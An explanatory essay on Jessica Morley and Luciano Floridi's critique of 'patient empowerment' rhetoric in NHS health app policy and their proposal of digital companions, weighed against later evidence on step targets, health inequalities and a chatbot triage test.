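# Jessica Morley and Luciano Floridi on patient empowerment, health apps and the ethics of AI in health care

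## The two papers and the health policy they addressed

Jessica Morley and Luciano Floridi are researchers in digital ethics, the study of how people ought to use data and computing. In 2019 and 2020, when both were at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, they published two linked arguments about technology in health care. One is about health apps in the National Health Service (NHS), the publicly funded system that provides most health care in the United Kingdom. The other is about artificial intelligence (AI) in health systems generally. AI here mostly means software that has learned from medical data to do tasks such as spotting abnormalities in scans.

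In *The Limits of Empowerment*, Morley and Floridi (2019) argue that describing health apps as empowering makes patients responsible for outcomes they often cannot control. They want the NHS to treat the apps instead as "digital companions" that give patients more or less control over decisions depending on the person and the situation.

The second piece, Morley and Floridi's *An ethically mindful approach to AI for health care* (2020), is a short comment in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They argue that regulation alone cannot deal with the ethical risks of health AI, which affect relationships, groups, institutions and societies as well as individual patients. They call for an internationally standardised ethical review that health systems would complete before buying or using any AI product.

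### The authors and the order of the writings

Floridi was Oxford's professor of philosophy and ethics of information. The philosophy of information studies what information is, and treats people, institutions and machines alike as things that produce, hold and exchange it. Several ideas in these writings come from his earlier work. One is that people who track their health meet a version of themselves made of data. Morley and Floridi develop this into the "digital medical gaze", which means looking at oneself through one's data and judging oneself as a clinician would. Another is "soft ethics", Floridi's term for deciding what ought to be done after complying with the law. He has since moved to Yale University, and signs a notice of *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*, with a closing date in March 2026, as John K. Castle Professor in the Practice of Cognitive Science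 and the centre's founding director.

Morley had experience of making health policy. NHS England's *Posts by Jess Morley* lists her as a technology adviser to the Department of Health and Social Care, the ministry responsible for the NHS in England. The same page also lists her as a master's student at the Oxford Internet Institute and a research assistant in its Digital Ethics Lab, where she worked with Floridi. In BMJ Future Health's *Jessica Morley*, a profile in her own words, she says she led and co-wrote the government's code of conduct for data-driven health technology. According to her CV on Bold.pro, she moved in April 2019 to NHSX, a new joint team for digitising health and care, and left in January 2020. She then did a doctorate at Oxford under Floridi, from October 2020 to December 2023 according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Jess Morley* page, and joined him at Yale as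 a postdoctoral researcher. She still held that post in June 2025, when she gave an interview for Digital Health News' *Morley*.

Morley and Floridi submitted *The Limits of Empowerment* to *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 15 March 2019. The journal accepted it on 28 May, put it online on 6 June and printed it in its 2020 volume, which is why some citations give the later year. On 11 July 2019, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a two-page version for policymakers, *Enabling digital health companionship is better than empowerment* (Morley and Floridi, 2019), which extended the criticism to the national strategies of Ireland and Australia and used endometriosis as its example. At the end of August, after the government announced a £250 million laboratory called the NHS AI Lab, Morley and Floridi responded with a preprint, *NHS AI Lab* (2019), in which they asked for an ethics advisory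 board. This preprint was the forerunner of the *Lancet* comment of 25 January 2020.

These dates and Morley's career show that much of the criticism came from an insider. She submitted the first paper while advising the ministry, and by the time it appeared she was working for NHSX, which by January 2020 at the latest had taken over the programme she was criticising. The second argument concerns the NHS code of conduct, which she helped to write. In *An ethically-minded approach to AI for healthcare* (2020), a question-and-answer page by Floridi and Morley that accompanied the *Lancet* comment, Floridi objects that the code concentrates on protecting the individual. Given Morley's position, the criticism is hard to attribute to ignorance of what officials intended. She and Floridi may still have misread the programme, though, and on one point there is reason to think they did.

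### Health apps and "Empower the Person"

These tools are known as mHealth, short for mobile health. They run on phones, wearables and other wireless devices, and range from step counters to symptom checkers. The term has no agreed definition. Morley and Floridi took most of their list (apps, phones, patient monitors, personal digital assistants) from a 2011 World Health Organization survey, and added software that does the work of a medical device by itself. The category is so wide that what is true of a step counter may be false of a heart monitor that a cardiologist has prescribed. Morley and Floridi give this as a reason to doubt that every such tool could have the same "empowering" effect on everyone.

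They open their paper with a speech by Jeremy Hunt, then the UK health secretary, at a health conference in Manchester on 12 September 2017. In his *Keynote address*, Hunt (2017) asked what medicine might look like when the NHS turned 80, in 2028. He said people might go to a computer for a diagnosis before they went to a doctor, and power would pass from doctors to patients as patients used technology to put themselves "in the driving seat of their own healthcare destiny". He described the first decade of the century as being about access and waiting times, and the second as being about quality and safety. The 2020s, he said, would be the "patient power decade", when the ancient master-servant relationship between doctors and patients would be reversed.

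Morley and Floridi quote Hunt's remark in his Manchester speech that people might come to see any symptom of disease as "a sign of failure", but they leave out the next sentence, in which he explains that medicine would by then aim to catch diseases before they cause symptoms. The omission makes the remark sound harsher than it did in the speech. The full passage is about late detection, and Hunt did not say whose failure it would be. A later passage, which they do not quote, illustrates their worry better. Hunt imagined a patient with diabetes whose GP prescribes exercise and whose Fitbit, with the patient's consent, sends its readings to the medical record. Doctor and patient could then have "maybe a more honest discussion you would like" about how much exercise the patient was really taking. Although the speech was about patient power, the device in this example gives the doctor a way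 to check up on the patient.

The promises were mostly practical. The government's summary, *Health Secretary challenges NHS to deliver digital services nationwide* (2017), lists seven things every patient in England should be able to do through an app by the end of 2018. They include reaching the NHS's telephone advice service, reading one's own record, booking a GP appointment, ordering repeat prescriptions and getting support with a long-term condition.

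NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, set about this through a programme called "Empower the Person". It published a first "roadmap" of planned digital services in February 2018 and a third that September. In NHS England's *Launching the third 'Empower the Person' roadmap* (2018), its chief digital officer, Juliet Bauer, described the goal as a change of culture. Patients would stop depending on their doctor for information and for help with the simplest needs, and the two would have "a more level exchange". Bauer reported that the NHS website had received 31.1 million visits since mid-August. The Apps Library, a catalogue of health apps that the NHS had assessed, held just over 70 apps and had received some 14,500 visits "in recent months". So the self-tracking apps that trouble Morley and Floridi most were a small part of what people used at the time, and much of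 the programme consisted of web pages, bookings and access to records.

Officials nevertheless tied all of it to empowerment. In *Empowering people*, part of its 2019 Long Term Plan, the NHS promised that people would be empowered by "the ability to access, manage and contribute to digital tools, information and services". This is close to the empowerment narrative, the claim that giving people their health data puts them in control of their health. Yet the same document describes patients sending in readings from scales and blood pressure cuffs so that a health adviser or clinician can contact them when the numbers look worrying, which leaves much of the work with the clinician.

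Morley and Floridi explain in a footnote why they chose England's programme as their target. Policies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe also promote digital tools in the name of the patient, but England's programme was national and central, and its name showed how heavily NHS England relied on that idea.

### Where "empowerment" came from

Morley and Floridi, drawing on earlier histories, date the first use of "empowerment" as a slogan to the late 1970s and find no single source for it. Civil rights campaigners, the women's movement, anti-racist groups, self-help groups and consumer advocates all used the word, but with different aims. Consumer advocates meant giving people a choice between services. The liberation movements meant enabling people to change their position in society, which a wider choice of services may not do. The word's frequency in English books peaked around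 the turn of the century.

Patient empowerment became popular in British health policy in the 1990s and early 2000s, partly because the NHS was struggling to meet its costs. Governments turned from treating illness towards preventing it, which required people to do more for themselves. The internet reached the public in the same years, and policymakers and researchers began to speak of the "expert patient". They reasoned roughly that people would find health information online, that this would raise their self-esteem, and that higher self-esteem would lead them to take an active part in their care and live better as a result. Phones and wearables later added data about the patient's own body, and the same reasoning carried over to that data.

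The financial motive remained. In slides for a citizens' assembly in south-west England in January 2020, Halliday (2021), the implementation lead for Empower the Person, listed the programme's aims as better health, a better experience of care, less pressure on the system and good use of taxpayers' money. There is nothing wrong with wanting both to help patients and to save money, but savings are not evidence of empowerment, because a patient who manages alone saves the NHS money whether or not that patient feels, or is, more in control.

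Empowerment has no settled meaning, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence of it. Morley and Floridi rely here on a literature review, *Conceptualising patient empowerment* by Bravo, Edwards and colleagues (2015), which searched five databases for articles from the previous five years and found 67 that defined patient empowerment. The most common definition, which Funnell and colleagues had written for diabetes care, appeared in only 11% of them. Another 38% cited no published definition. Some writers meant a process that patients go through, some a principle such as self-determination, and others a type of training programme.

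The 11% figure is based on citations, and two articles can cite different papers while meaning much the same thing. Bravo and colleagues found enough common ground, using 19 interviews as well, to draw a single map of the concept. But the differences between definitions still have consequences. Funnell and colleagues consider people empowered when they know enough to decide, have "sufficient control and resources to implement their decisions", and have the experience to judge how those decisions turned out. Access to one's medical record helps with the first condition but does little for the second. A health service could therefore truthfully report that an app had empowered a million people in the Long Term Plan's sense, even if hardly any of them met Funnell and colleagues' definition. A decade after Bravo and colleagues' review, Varela, Gallamore and colleagues (2025), in *Patient empowerment*,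 still found neither an agreed definition nor an agreed way to assess it.

### Three models of doctor and patient

An older argument about who should decide on treatment underlies the argument about words. Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, split a medical decision into three stages: doctor and patient exchange information, somebody weighs the options, and somebody chooses. Their three models differ in who does what at each stage.

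In the paternalist model, the doctor picks the treatment that seems best, without needing to ask what the patient values, and the patient goes along. In the informed model, the doctor explains the options with their benefits and risks, and the patient alone weighs them and chooses. The doctor has no further legitimate role and, on the strict version, should keep quiet even if the patient seems to be making a poor choice. In shared decision-making, the doctor and patient both take part at every stage. They exchange information, say which treatment they each prefer and why, and agree on one together.

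Charles and colleagues described these as pure types. They expected real consultations to mix them or switch between them partway through, as when a patient who first wanted a joint decision learns enough to make it alone. They also thought the choice of model mattered most in serious illness with several treatments whose outcomes are uncertain, and hardly at all for a rash with a simple remedy.

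Morley and Floridi use the models to tell a history of the NHS. In their account, it began in 1948 as a paternalist service, and policy moved to the informed model between the 1960s and the 1990s, under Conservative and Labour governments. They think Empower the Person still rests on that model. NHS England described the programme differently. In its *Empowering people in their care*, written in February 2019 to go with the fourth roadmap, Bauer's successor, Tara Donnelly, listed shared decision-making first among the aims that the digital services were to support. She used the language of the third model, explaining shared decision-making as an expectation that people are "equal decision makers with clinicians".

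Morley and Floridi answer this with a point about shared decision-making in general, not about Donnelly's text. They argue that models of shared decision-making do not specify who must act after the discussion. The arrangement becomes paternalist again if the clinician takes charge, and works like the informed model if the patient does. In their view, the second outcome is the usual one because policymakers have rejected paternalism. The definitions by Charles and colleagues support the claim that the models do not specify who must act, because their three stages end with the choice of treatment and leave out the months of tablets, diets or exercise that may follow. Morley and Floridi offer no figures on whether shared decisions in the NHS usually leave the patient to carry them out alone.

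## How health apps can shift responsibility onto patients

A patient who agrees with a doctor to exercise more still has to do the exercise. Morley and Floridi argue that health apps add to this burden by encouraging everyone, including the patient, to see a poor result as the patient's own doing. Later research can test some of the six steps in their argument, but others are interpretations of what it means to look at oneself through data, which trials cannot settle.

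In a hypothetical case, Anna works in a call centre, sits for most of the day and walks about 2,000 steps. Her GP suggests exercise, and she installs a step counter with a daily target of 10,000.

### From data to self-judgement

The first step is a cycle of knowledge, awareness, reflection and action, which Morley and Floridi take from a 2014 paper by Garcia and colleagues on the design of health systems. Anna reads in her medical record that her blood pressure is high. The step counter makes her aware of how little she walks. She connects the two facts and decides to walk to work.

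Morley and Floridi say that "Empower the Person" relies on this cycle. The cycle is their reconstruction, and they complain that the NHS never explains in its policies exactly how access to data will empower anyone. In a footnote, they call the underlying logic "cybernetic", meaning that it treats a person as a stable system that returns to balance when someone adjusts the inputs, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. They quote the writer Thomas Goetz, who describes health as the single output of choices about food, exercise, sleep and doctors' orders. But Anna's blood pressure also depends on her age and genes, which the cycle leaves out.

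The second step is the digital medical gaze. The app combines Anna's readings into a "data double", and if she thinks a doctor would call this double unhealthy, she tries to change herself. Morley and Floridi compare this with what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called care of the self, in which people watch for their own faults and try to overcome them. Foucault thought such watching always involved power. Here, whoever decided what the app should count holds part of that power. If Anna spends an evening looking after her father, for example, the app records only the 2,100 steps she walked.

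Morley and Floridi support this step mostly with social theory, but it suggests a testable prediction that some users will feel worse about themselves. Cao, Cao and Sutherland (2025), in *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*, reviewed 15 studies and listed 26 unintended effects, 22 of them negative. One is the "boomerang", where an outcome moves in the opposite direction from the one intended. In a Danish experiment, text messages meant to improve adolescents' diets seem to have made participants less confident that they could eat well. Cao and colleagues suggest that the daily messages kept reminding them that they were failing at something difficult. In an American randomised trial with 205 maternity patients, those who received an app ended up less "activated", or ready to manage their own care, than those who did not.

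Both results fit the idea of the gaze, but they don't show how often the gaze does harm, because Cao and colleagues included only studies that mentioned an unintended effect.

### The 10,000-step target

The third step is the baseline, the standard the app gives Anna for judging her data double. Morley and Floridi object that people with clinical or political authority choose the baselines, sometimes for their own purposes and sometimes on poor evidence, and that people then treat the numbers as objective knowledge. They also hold that nobody can promote one kind of healthy behaviour over another without some view of what a good life is. They say one has to ask which health outcomes an app promotes, and why, before concluding that none of this matters if people become healthier.

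Morley and Floridi give the example of the target of 10,000 steps a day. In their view, it amounts to little more than the idea that some activity is better than none, and how many extra steps would help depends on how active a person already is. *Daily steps and all-cause mortality*, a 2022 analysis of 15 cohorts with 47,471 adults, also found little evidence for the 10,000-step target.

Ding, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults*, reviewed 57 studies that measured people's steps with a device and then followed their health, and pooled the results of 31. Compared with people who walked 2,000 steps a day, those who walked 7,000 had a 47% lower risk of death, a 38% lower risk of dementia and a 14% lower risk of type 2 diabetes. For deaths, new cardiovascular disease, dementia and falls, the risk began to fall more slowly with each extra step at around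 5,000 to 7,000 steps a day.

Suppose Anna works her way up to 7,000 steps a day by the spring. In these studies, people who walked that much had about half the death rate of those who walked as little as she used to. Despite her large improvement, the app still shows her 30% short of her target every day because its baseline is 10,000 steps.

People who are already ill tend to walk less, so illness may explain part of the difference. Ding and colleagues name such confounding as a limitation and rate the certainty of most of the results as moderate. For some outcomes, including diabetes and depressive symptoms, risk kept falling steadily as steps rose, and the researchers still consider 10,000 steps a viable target for more active people. The Finnish clinical guideline service Käypä hoito describes the improvement beyond 7,000 steps as small.

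Changing the app's step target would help Anna but leave much of the objection unanswered. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, pointed out that the studies covered generally healthy people, so the findings do not easily apply to someone with a chronic condition. The expert also thought that even an extra 1,000 steps a day brings benefits. Like Morley and Floridi's reasoning, this favours setting a target from the user's own starting point. Data on how health benefits vary with step count also cannot settle whether Anna should have gone for a walk that evening or stayed with her father.

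### How visibility turns into blame

The fourth step matters most morally. Morley and Floridi distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility means being in charge of achieving an outcome, and backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame if it isn't achieved. Patients have always had some of both. Someone with tonsillitis is responsible for finishing the antibiotics, and is partly to blame if the infection returns because they skipped doses.

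An app widens this responsibility by making more of the body visible. *‘Personal health surveillance’*, a paper on mHealth and responsibility, points out that these tools often monitor bodily processes that behaviour affects but nobody controls directly. Anna can choose to take a walk, for example, but she can't choose her blood pressure. Yet once she can see her steps, sleep and heart rate, it seems to follow that she can control them, and that she should. If her blood pressure stays high, the record of missed targets can be used to explain why.

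Morley and Floridi find the same change in the vocabulary of health policy, where "user" was replacing "patient". In the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of the "sick role", a patient is passive and free of responsibility, whereas a user is supposed to be active and can therefore be a bad user. Morley and Floridi expect the problem to grow as health records take in genetic data, which are hard to interpret and describe something no one can change. People could then be in a "quasi-contract" to achieve a degree of wellness they cannot reach.

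This step is a conceptual argument that includes a prediction, and there is little evidence for the prediction. Morley and Floridi cite other writers who call empowerment a mechanism for blaming victims, but they give no case of a doctor or a health service blaming someone because of an app's data. Blame is also absent from the 26 effects that Cao and colleagues list. Some of those effects would instead shift responsibility away from patients. In studies from Burkina Faso and the United States, there were signs that patients might come to rely too much on an mHealth system and wait for it, or for a health worker, to prompt them to seek care.

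Still, the absence of blame from the list is weak evidence that it does not happen. One of the 15 studies, a trial of voice messages about contraception in Bangladesh, found an increase in violence by husbands by asking closed questions that named specific violent acts. The researchers also asked an open question about good and bad effects of taking part, and concluded that closed questions were needed to measure this kind of violence. If participants can leave violence out of their answers to an open question, they could easily leave out a GP's remark about missed step targets.

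### Deciding to walk and being able to

In the autumn Anna's employer moves her to late shifts. Her route home is dark, her father needs more help, and she falls back to 2,000 steps. She has the same information as before and still thinks walking is a good idea.

Her situation illustrates the fifth step, which rests on a distinction Morley and Floridi take from a 2017 paper by Owens and Cribb on wearable devices. Anna has procedural autonomy, the ability to reach a reasoned decision, but she has lost much of her relational autonomy, the ability to act on that decision in her actual circumstances. Morley and Floridi argue that "Empower the Person" promoted procedural autonomy, while health depends on relational autonomy. Income, education, gender, race and confidence with technology affect what people can do with their data. They therefore expect apps to widen health inequalities, and blame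 to fall on people who could hardly have met the standard.

Trials can test this, unlike the digital medical gaze. In *The effectiveness of digital interventions for increasing physical activity*, Western, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) gathered 19 randomised trials of programmes that used websites, apps, text messages or activity trackers. The control groups received no digital programme. In one Welsh trial, adults already referred to an exercise scheme also received an activity monitor and a web portal. Western and colleagues grouped the participants by income, education, occupation or the deprivation of their area, often using raw data from the original researchers.

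The programmes raised physical activity by 0.34 standard deviations among better-off participants (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.45). Among worse-off participants the estimate was 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20), so the programmes may have had no effect on them. If the standard deviation of daily steps in a group is 3,000, these estimates amount to about 1,000 extra steps a day for better-off participants and fewer than 200 for worse-off participants. The programmes most often used self-monitoring, goal-setting and feedback, which is nearly the same cycle as in the first step of Morley and Floridi's argument. Adding more techniques made no detectable difference.

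This is the best evidence for any of the six steps, though it has gaps. The trials randomised 5,419 people, but the analysis could include only 2,340. Ten of the 19 trials relied on participants to report their own activity. A small benefit for poorer participants is also possible, since the interval reaches 0.20.

The result also does not explain why the programmes worked less well for poorer participants. Western and colleagues suggest that better-off people have more free time, more money and better surroundings for exercise, which would be a difference in relational autonomy. They also suggest that poorer participants may find digital health information harder to use. Difficulty understanding the data would reduce their procedural autonomy as well. The trials did not establish whether the two groups used the programmes equally.

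A newer review, *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors* (König, Forbes and colleagues, 2025), covered 88 observational studies, some with data from commercial apps such as MyFitnessPal and Noom. Better-off people were mostly more likely to start using these tools, but they did not use them more or get better results. König and colleagues deliberately looked outside trials because trial volunteers are often unrepresentative, but people who choose to download a diet app are a select group too. A low-paid worker who installs one and keeps using it may have more time or determination than most people on the same wage. The two reviews are therefore compatible, because apps may work about equally well for the richer and poorer people who seek them out and still do little for poorer people when a health service gives them to everybody, as the NHS proposed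 to do.

Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors*, combined 41 earlier reviews. Six of them compared income groups on physical activity, and in five the low-income adults did worse. "Worse" could refer to access, participation, persistence or results, so the count is better evidence that poorer people lose out at some stage than that the tools fail once people use them. The count is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues had low or very low confidence in 28 of the 35 systematic reviews they graded, and they classed Western and colleagues' fairly clear result as mixed.

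Chatbots add a different difficulty because they may advise Anna on whether to see a doctor, whereas a step counter gives her a number. *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI* (Galatzan, Dudding and Johnson, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in May 2026. The chatbot did well on many routine cases, but it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of non-urgent cases, and inconsistently recognised suicidal thoughts that called for crisis care.

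A person who follows such advice may reason well from bad information, so blaming them would be unfair even if they had all the time and money they needed. The figures cover only the chatbot's recommendations, so they don't show what real patients would do with them. Galatzan and colleagues worry more about clinicians than patients being held responsible for mistakes. They write that professional licensing in the United States still places most of the responsibility on clinicians, including for decisions influenced by AI systems they did not choose. Clinicians can therefore remain legally responsible while patients feel, or other people think, that the patients are at fault.

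### Nudges

The sixth step returns to paternalism, which empowerment was supposed to replace. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others. For example, Anna's phone buzzes at six o'clock to show her that a ring on the screen is nearly closed. Software can nudge her continuously and adjust each prompt to her data, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hyper-nudging". Morley and Floridi argue that the app treats Anna as permanently incomplete, much as paternalistic medicine treated the sick, and then steers her towards actions someone else has chosen.

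Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, reply that a nudge is acceptable if the person knows about it and the reason for it. Morley and Floridi answer that such a nudge is still paternalistic. They accept paternalism in some cases, such as stopping someone from jumping in front of a train, but they object that a programme promoted as giving people control may be steering them in ways they can't see. If so, blaming Anna in the fourth step is doubly misplaced, because the app's designers helped to make the choices she is blamed for.

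Morley and Floridi's argument is almost entirely conceptual, and its one statistic gives it little support. They cite an estimate that 16.4% of adults in England, or 7.1 million people, were functionally illiterate in 2018, and doubt that such a population can resist suggestions based on data. But people can notice a phone alert without reading well, and even fluent readers may not know why they received it. Morley and Floridi also say that NHS patients cannot switch to another provider. That is true of much NHS care, but a patient can delete a step counter. In practice, the patient would not be free to do so if their GP expected to see the readings, as in the example of the diabetic patient's Fitbit in Hunt's speech.

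### Where the responsibility was before

We can say that responsibility has shifted onto patients only if we know where it was before or where it belongs. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen raises this problem in *Shifting Tasks, Shifting Baselines*, a July 2026 editorial, about Jesse Gray's article on mHealth and the "shifting" of medical tasks. A "baseline" here is the original or proper place of a task. Cohen finds three possible baselines in Gray's article. The historical baseline is who used to do the task, the normative baseline is who ought to do it, and the epistemic baseline requires a reliable process behind the task wherever it ends up.

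Each standard is harder to apply than it looks. History gives no fixed starting point for who should do the work of care. Families in many Asian hospitals do work that nurses do in the United States, and doctors once did not attend most births. The epistemic standard may overstate how much of medicine rests on strong evidence. When an American campaign against unnecessary care began in 2012, nine specialist societies listed 45 common tests and treatments that lacked such evidence.

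Cohen's question also applies to Morley and Floridi. Walking was never the doctor's job, and Morley and Floridi concede in their antibiotic example that patients have long been responsible for their part in treatment. Anna has taken on a narrower task, which is to measure herself every day and interpret the results against a standard she did not choose. Cohen also asks whether Gray's argument would lose anything important if it never mentioned shifting. Morley and Floridi's argument would lose little, because a badly chosen target, blame for what a patient cannot change and hidden steering are objectionable no matter who had the task before.

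*Mobile health technology and empowerment* (2024), an article in *Bioethics*, states their complaint more exactly. It sets out five requirements for empowerment: knowledge, control, responsibility, good options and healthy desires. When some of these are missing, an app may produce only a feeling of empowerment, and leave the burden of change on people who cannot bring it about. Responsibility is one of the requirements, so the wrong is giving people responsibility without control or good options. Anna in the autumn has the knowledge, the desire and the responsibility, but few good options. The requirement of healthy desires is awkward, though, because someone has to decide which desires are healthy, and Morley and Floridi's objection to baselines applies to that decision too.

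Morley and Floridi report the philosopher Per-Anders Tengland's view that empowerment is generally less likely to lead to victim-blaming than programmes that aim to change behaviour. They note the disagreement but do not argue against him at length. The two positions may be closer than they seem. Morley and Floridi themselves say that an mHealth tool must change behaviour to count as empowering, and a step counter with a fixed target would ordinarily be called a behaviour-change programme. If empowerment means helping people gain control over aims of their own, Tengland can agree that Anna's app invites blame but deny that it empowered her. On that reading, the mistake is to call such an app empowering, and the blame it invites is no objection to the ideal of empowerment.

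## Digital companions as an alternative to empowerment

Morley and Floridi give up on the ideal of empowerment. They want the NHS to keep apps like Anna's but stop using the word "empowerment" for what they do. They accept that mHealth can free money for patients who need more intensive treatment, help people ask their doctors better questions, and let people with long-term conditions live more independently. They propose replacing empowerment with the idea of a digital companion, which allows the patient's share of control to vary.

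### Why the patient's role should vary

Morley and Floridi reject paternalism, the informed model and shared decision-making because each assumes an unchanging relationship between doctor and patient. They cite six studies of what people receiving care want to be called, or how far they want to lead decisions about it. The answers varied in all six, depending on factors such as trust in the clinician, confidence, and how new or severe the symptoms were. The setting also matters, since a consulting room adds weight to the doctor's opinion, while a conversation with an app at home favours the patient's.

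The idea is old in medicine. Thomas Szasz and Marc Hollender argued in 1956, and Mark Siegler in 1982, that the balance between doctor and patient should keep changing with circumstances. On this view paternalism and autonomy are compatible, because illness can reduce a person's ability to decide, and a doctor who temporarily takes charge may restore it. Morley and Floridi use the terms agency and patiency for taking the active or the passive part in a decision about care.

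Morley and Floridi also argue that if patients have a right to lead decisions about their treatment, they should have a right not to use that right. A patient who clearly chooses to follow the surgeon's recommendation without hearing about the alternatives is exercising autonomy, according to a post they quote from the Royal College of Surgeons' website. A health service that expects everybody to take control overrides this patient's wishes, much as a doctor who never asks overrides the wishes of a patient who wants to decide.

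The argument works only if the choice is real. One patient may leave a decision to her doctor because she trusts him, and another because nobody has ever explained the options to her and she doesn't expect anyone to listen. An app that records patients' preferences would enter "prefers the doctor to decide" for both.

### How a companion would work

A companion begins with a record of what the patient wants in different circumstances, what her life is like and who may see her data. Morley and Floridi borrow the term "volitional aid" for such a tool because it helps people act on their own wishes. The companion then gives the patient and clinician the same relevant information. The clinician will still know more about the treatment, and the patient more about living with the symptoms, but both will have all the information the decision depends on.

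Control can then move between them. Someone with diabetes may be happy to monitor the condition with wearables and hardly involve a clinician. Someone frightened by new symptoms may prefer to describe them to a chatbot, because she does not feel judged by it and knows that the results go straight to a clinician who will talk her through them. Morley and Floridi assume here that the chatbot has proved safe in rigorous tests. A clinician might also send dietary advice to a patient's MyFitnessPal account. The app would then suggest meals that follow the advice, suit the patient's tastes and fit the budget, and would show the patient that it had done so.

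Morley and Floridi admit that this last example is a kind of nudge, because the app changes the options in front of the patient. They require openness about it so that the companion avoids the hidden manipulation they object to in other apps, yet they also hold that openness does not stop a nudge from being paternalistic. The two claims are consistent if the patient's agreement makes the steering acceptable, and openness matters because patients can't agree to steering they don't know about. In that case, the moral justification depends mostly on the record of the patient's wishes, so that record needs to be accurate and easy to change.

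### Cystic fibrosis and endometriosis

Morley and Floridi illustrate the idea with a four-quadrant diagram. Their discussion of it considers how people differ in their potential for autonomy and their willingness to accept paternalistic intervention. To count as a companion, a tool must be able to move within and between the quadrants depending on who is using it. A step counter with a fixed target would fail because it treats every user alike. The same app may suit one person and harm another, so nobody can judge it good or bad for all users. Morley and Floridi do not say how to measure either potential for autonomy or willingness to accept intervention, so a developer could claim that almost any app with adjustable settings qualifies.

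Their main example is cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that affects the whole body. People's ability to manage it themselves varies with age, emotional wellbeing, income and where they live. In the diagram, apps for children belong in the top left corner and apps for adults in the bottom left. These positions describe intended use, but the way people actually use an app may place it in another corner.

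Morley and Floridi describe a young teenager learning to manage the disease as having a high potential for autonomy and little willingness to accept paternalism, but not yet knowing how different surroundings affect the disease. A suitable companion would monitor the teenager in the background and give direct instructions with explanations. An adult with years of practice may need only medication reminders, or a calculator to work out a dose when their routine changes.

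The teenager is the harder case, because the app watches and instructs someone who dislikes being told what to do. Morley and Floridi want it to do this in a "non-paternalistic fashion", but they don't describe what that would look like. Presumably a parent or doctor has decided that the teenager's need for instructions outweighs their own preference. This may well be right for a 13-year-old with a serious illness, but the diagram includes no rule for deciding when it is right.

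The other example, from *Enabling digital health companionship is better than empowerment*, is Citizen Endo, a Columbia University research project on endometriosis. In this painful disease, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and clinicians take 7 to 10 years to diagnose it. Citizen Endo lets patients record the symptoms they notice, whether or not doctors associate them with the disease. Morley and Floridi say this has not given patients greater control of their health, because official diagnosis and treatment still required surgery when they wrote. But patients can talk with their clinician on more equal terms, form groups and share what they know, at least if they are comfortable with digital health information.

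Citizen Endo is a more persuasive example because it avoids the baseline problem by starting from what the patient thinks is worth writing down. It does less to illustrate control shifting away from the clinician, who makes the diagnosis throughout.

### Evidence from the consulting room

The six studies of patients' preferences support the premise that people want different things at different times. They don't test whether an app can find out what someone wants and respond well. For that, Morley and Floridi cite a 2016 study by Valérie Carrard and colleagues. As they describe it, a GP under instruction adapted aspects of nonverbal dominance to the level of paternalism each patient said they preferred, and patients' outcomes were "considerably higher". Morley and Floridi give no figures and don't name the outcomes. The title of Carrard and colleagues' paper calls them "consultation outcomes",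 which need not mean better health.

The study gives some reason to think that patients respond well when a doctor adapts to them. It did not involve apps, though, and gives hardly any reason to think that a digital companion would have the same effect. A GP can see that a patient looks lost and change tone within seconds, while an app has to rely on stored preferences or guess from data. A doctor's manner also does not give the patient control, since a doctor can sit back, smile and nod, and still make the decision.

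### What a new name leaves unchanged

If the NHS only renamed Anna's step counter a companion, the device would still show her 10,000 steps and buzz at six o'clock. Morley and Floridi acknowledge in *Enabling digital health companionship is better than empowerment* that "reframing alone will not protect against the harms" of presenting digital tools as a utopia, and they call it an open question how to design a system that does. They end their longer paper by saying that the benefits will come only from responsible design with "society-in-the-loop".

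Morley and Floridi's criteria do require more than a change of name. If Anna's app met them, she could enter her late shifts and her father's illness, choose a target within reach, or turn the prompts off for the winter. This would deal with the baseline and perhaps with some of the blame. It would not light her road home or give her a free hour, so her relational autonomy would stay as it was. That is nearly as strong an argument against companions as against empowerment, although companions are at least not presented as giving users control. The app would also need to collect far more about her than her steps, which would enlarge the data double that worried Morley and Floridi.

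Nickel, Loosman and colleagues (2023), in *Justice and Empowerment Through Digital Health*, point out that companies have a commercial interest in keeping people engaged indefinitely, whereas a good digital companion for an experienced adult would often stay silent. They also repeat Burr and Morley's observation that practitioners who are paid only for face-to-face visits have a reason to discourage patients from treating themselves at home.

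Well-intentioned designs can also fail. Nickel and colleagues cite a study of a tracking system for people with cognitive impairment. The system's designers assumed that call-centre staff could work down a list of each client's friends and relatives, but some potential clients had hardly anyone to list. Others disliked being tracked and removed the device or tried to disable it.

### Repairing empowerment instead

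Other philosophers have kept the word "empowerment" and tried to correct how it is used. In *Empowerment through health self-testing apps*, Kapeller and Loosman (2023) examine apps that let people test themselves for a disease, such as SkinVision, whose advertising tells users to empower themselves by checking for skin cancer. They compare these promises with two World Health Organization definitions, both of which treat empowerment as a process. One describes health-care providers giving patients knowledge and skills in a setting that takes account of cultural differences, and the other describes people gaining greater control over decisions and actions that affect their health.

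Kapeller and Loosman distinguish the information in a positive result on such an app from knowledge of what to do. The user may not know whether the result is false, how serious the disease is or whom to ask. She controls when and where she takes the test, but the advertisements present this as control over her health, which nobody fully has. Kapeller and Loosman argue that the companies treat empowerment as a state users reach when they get the test result, and so overlook the clinician's help and the very different resources people start with.

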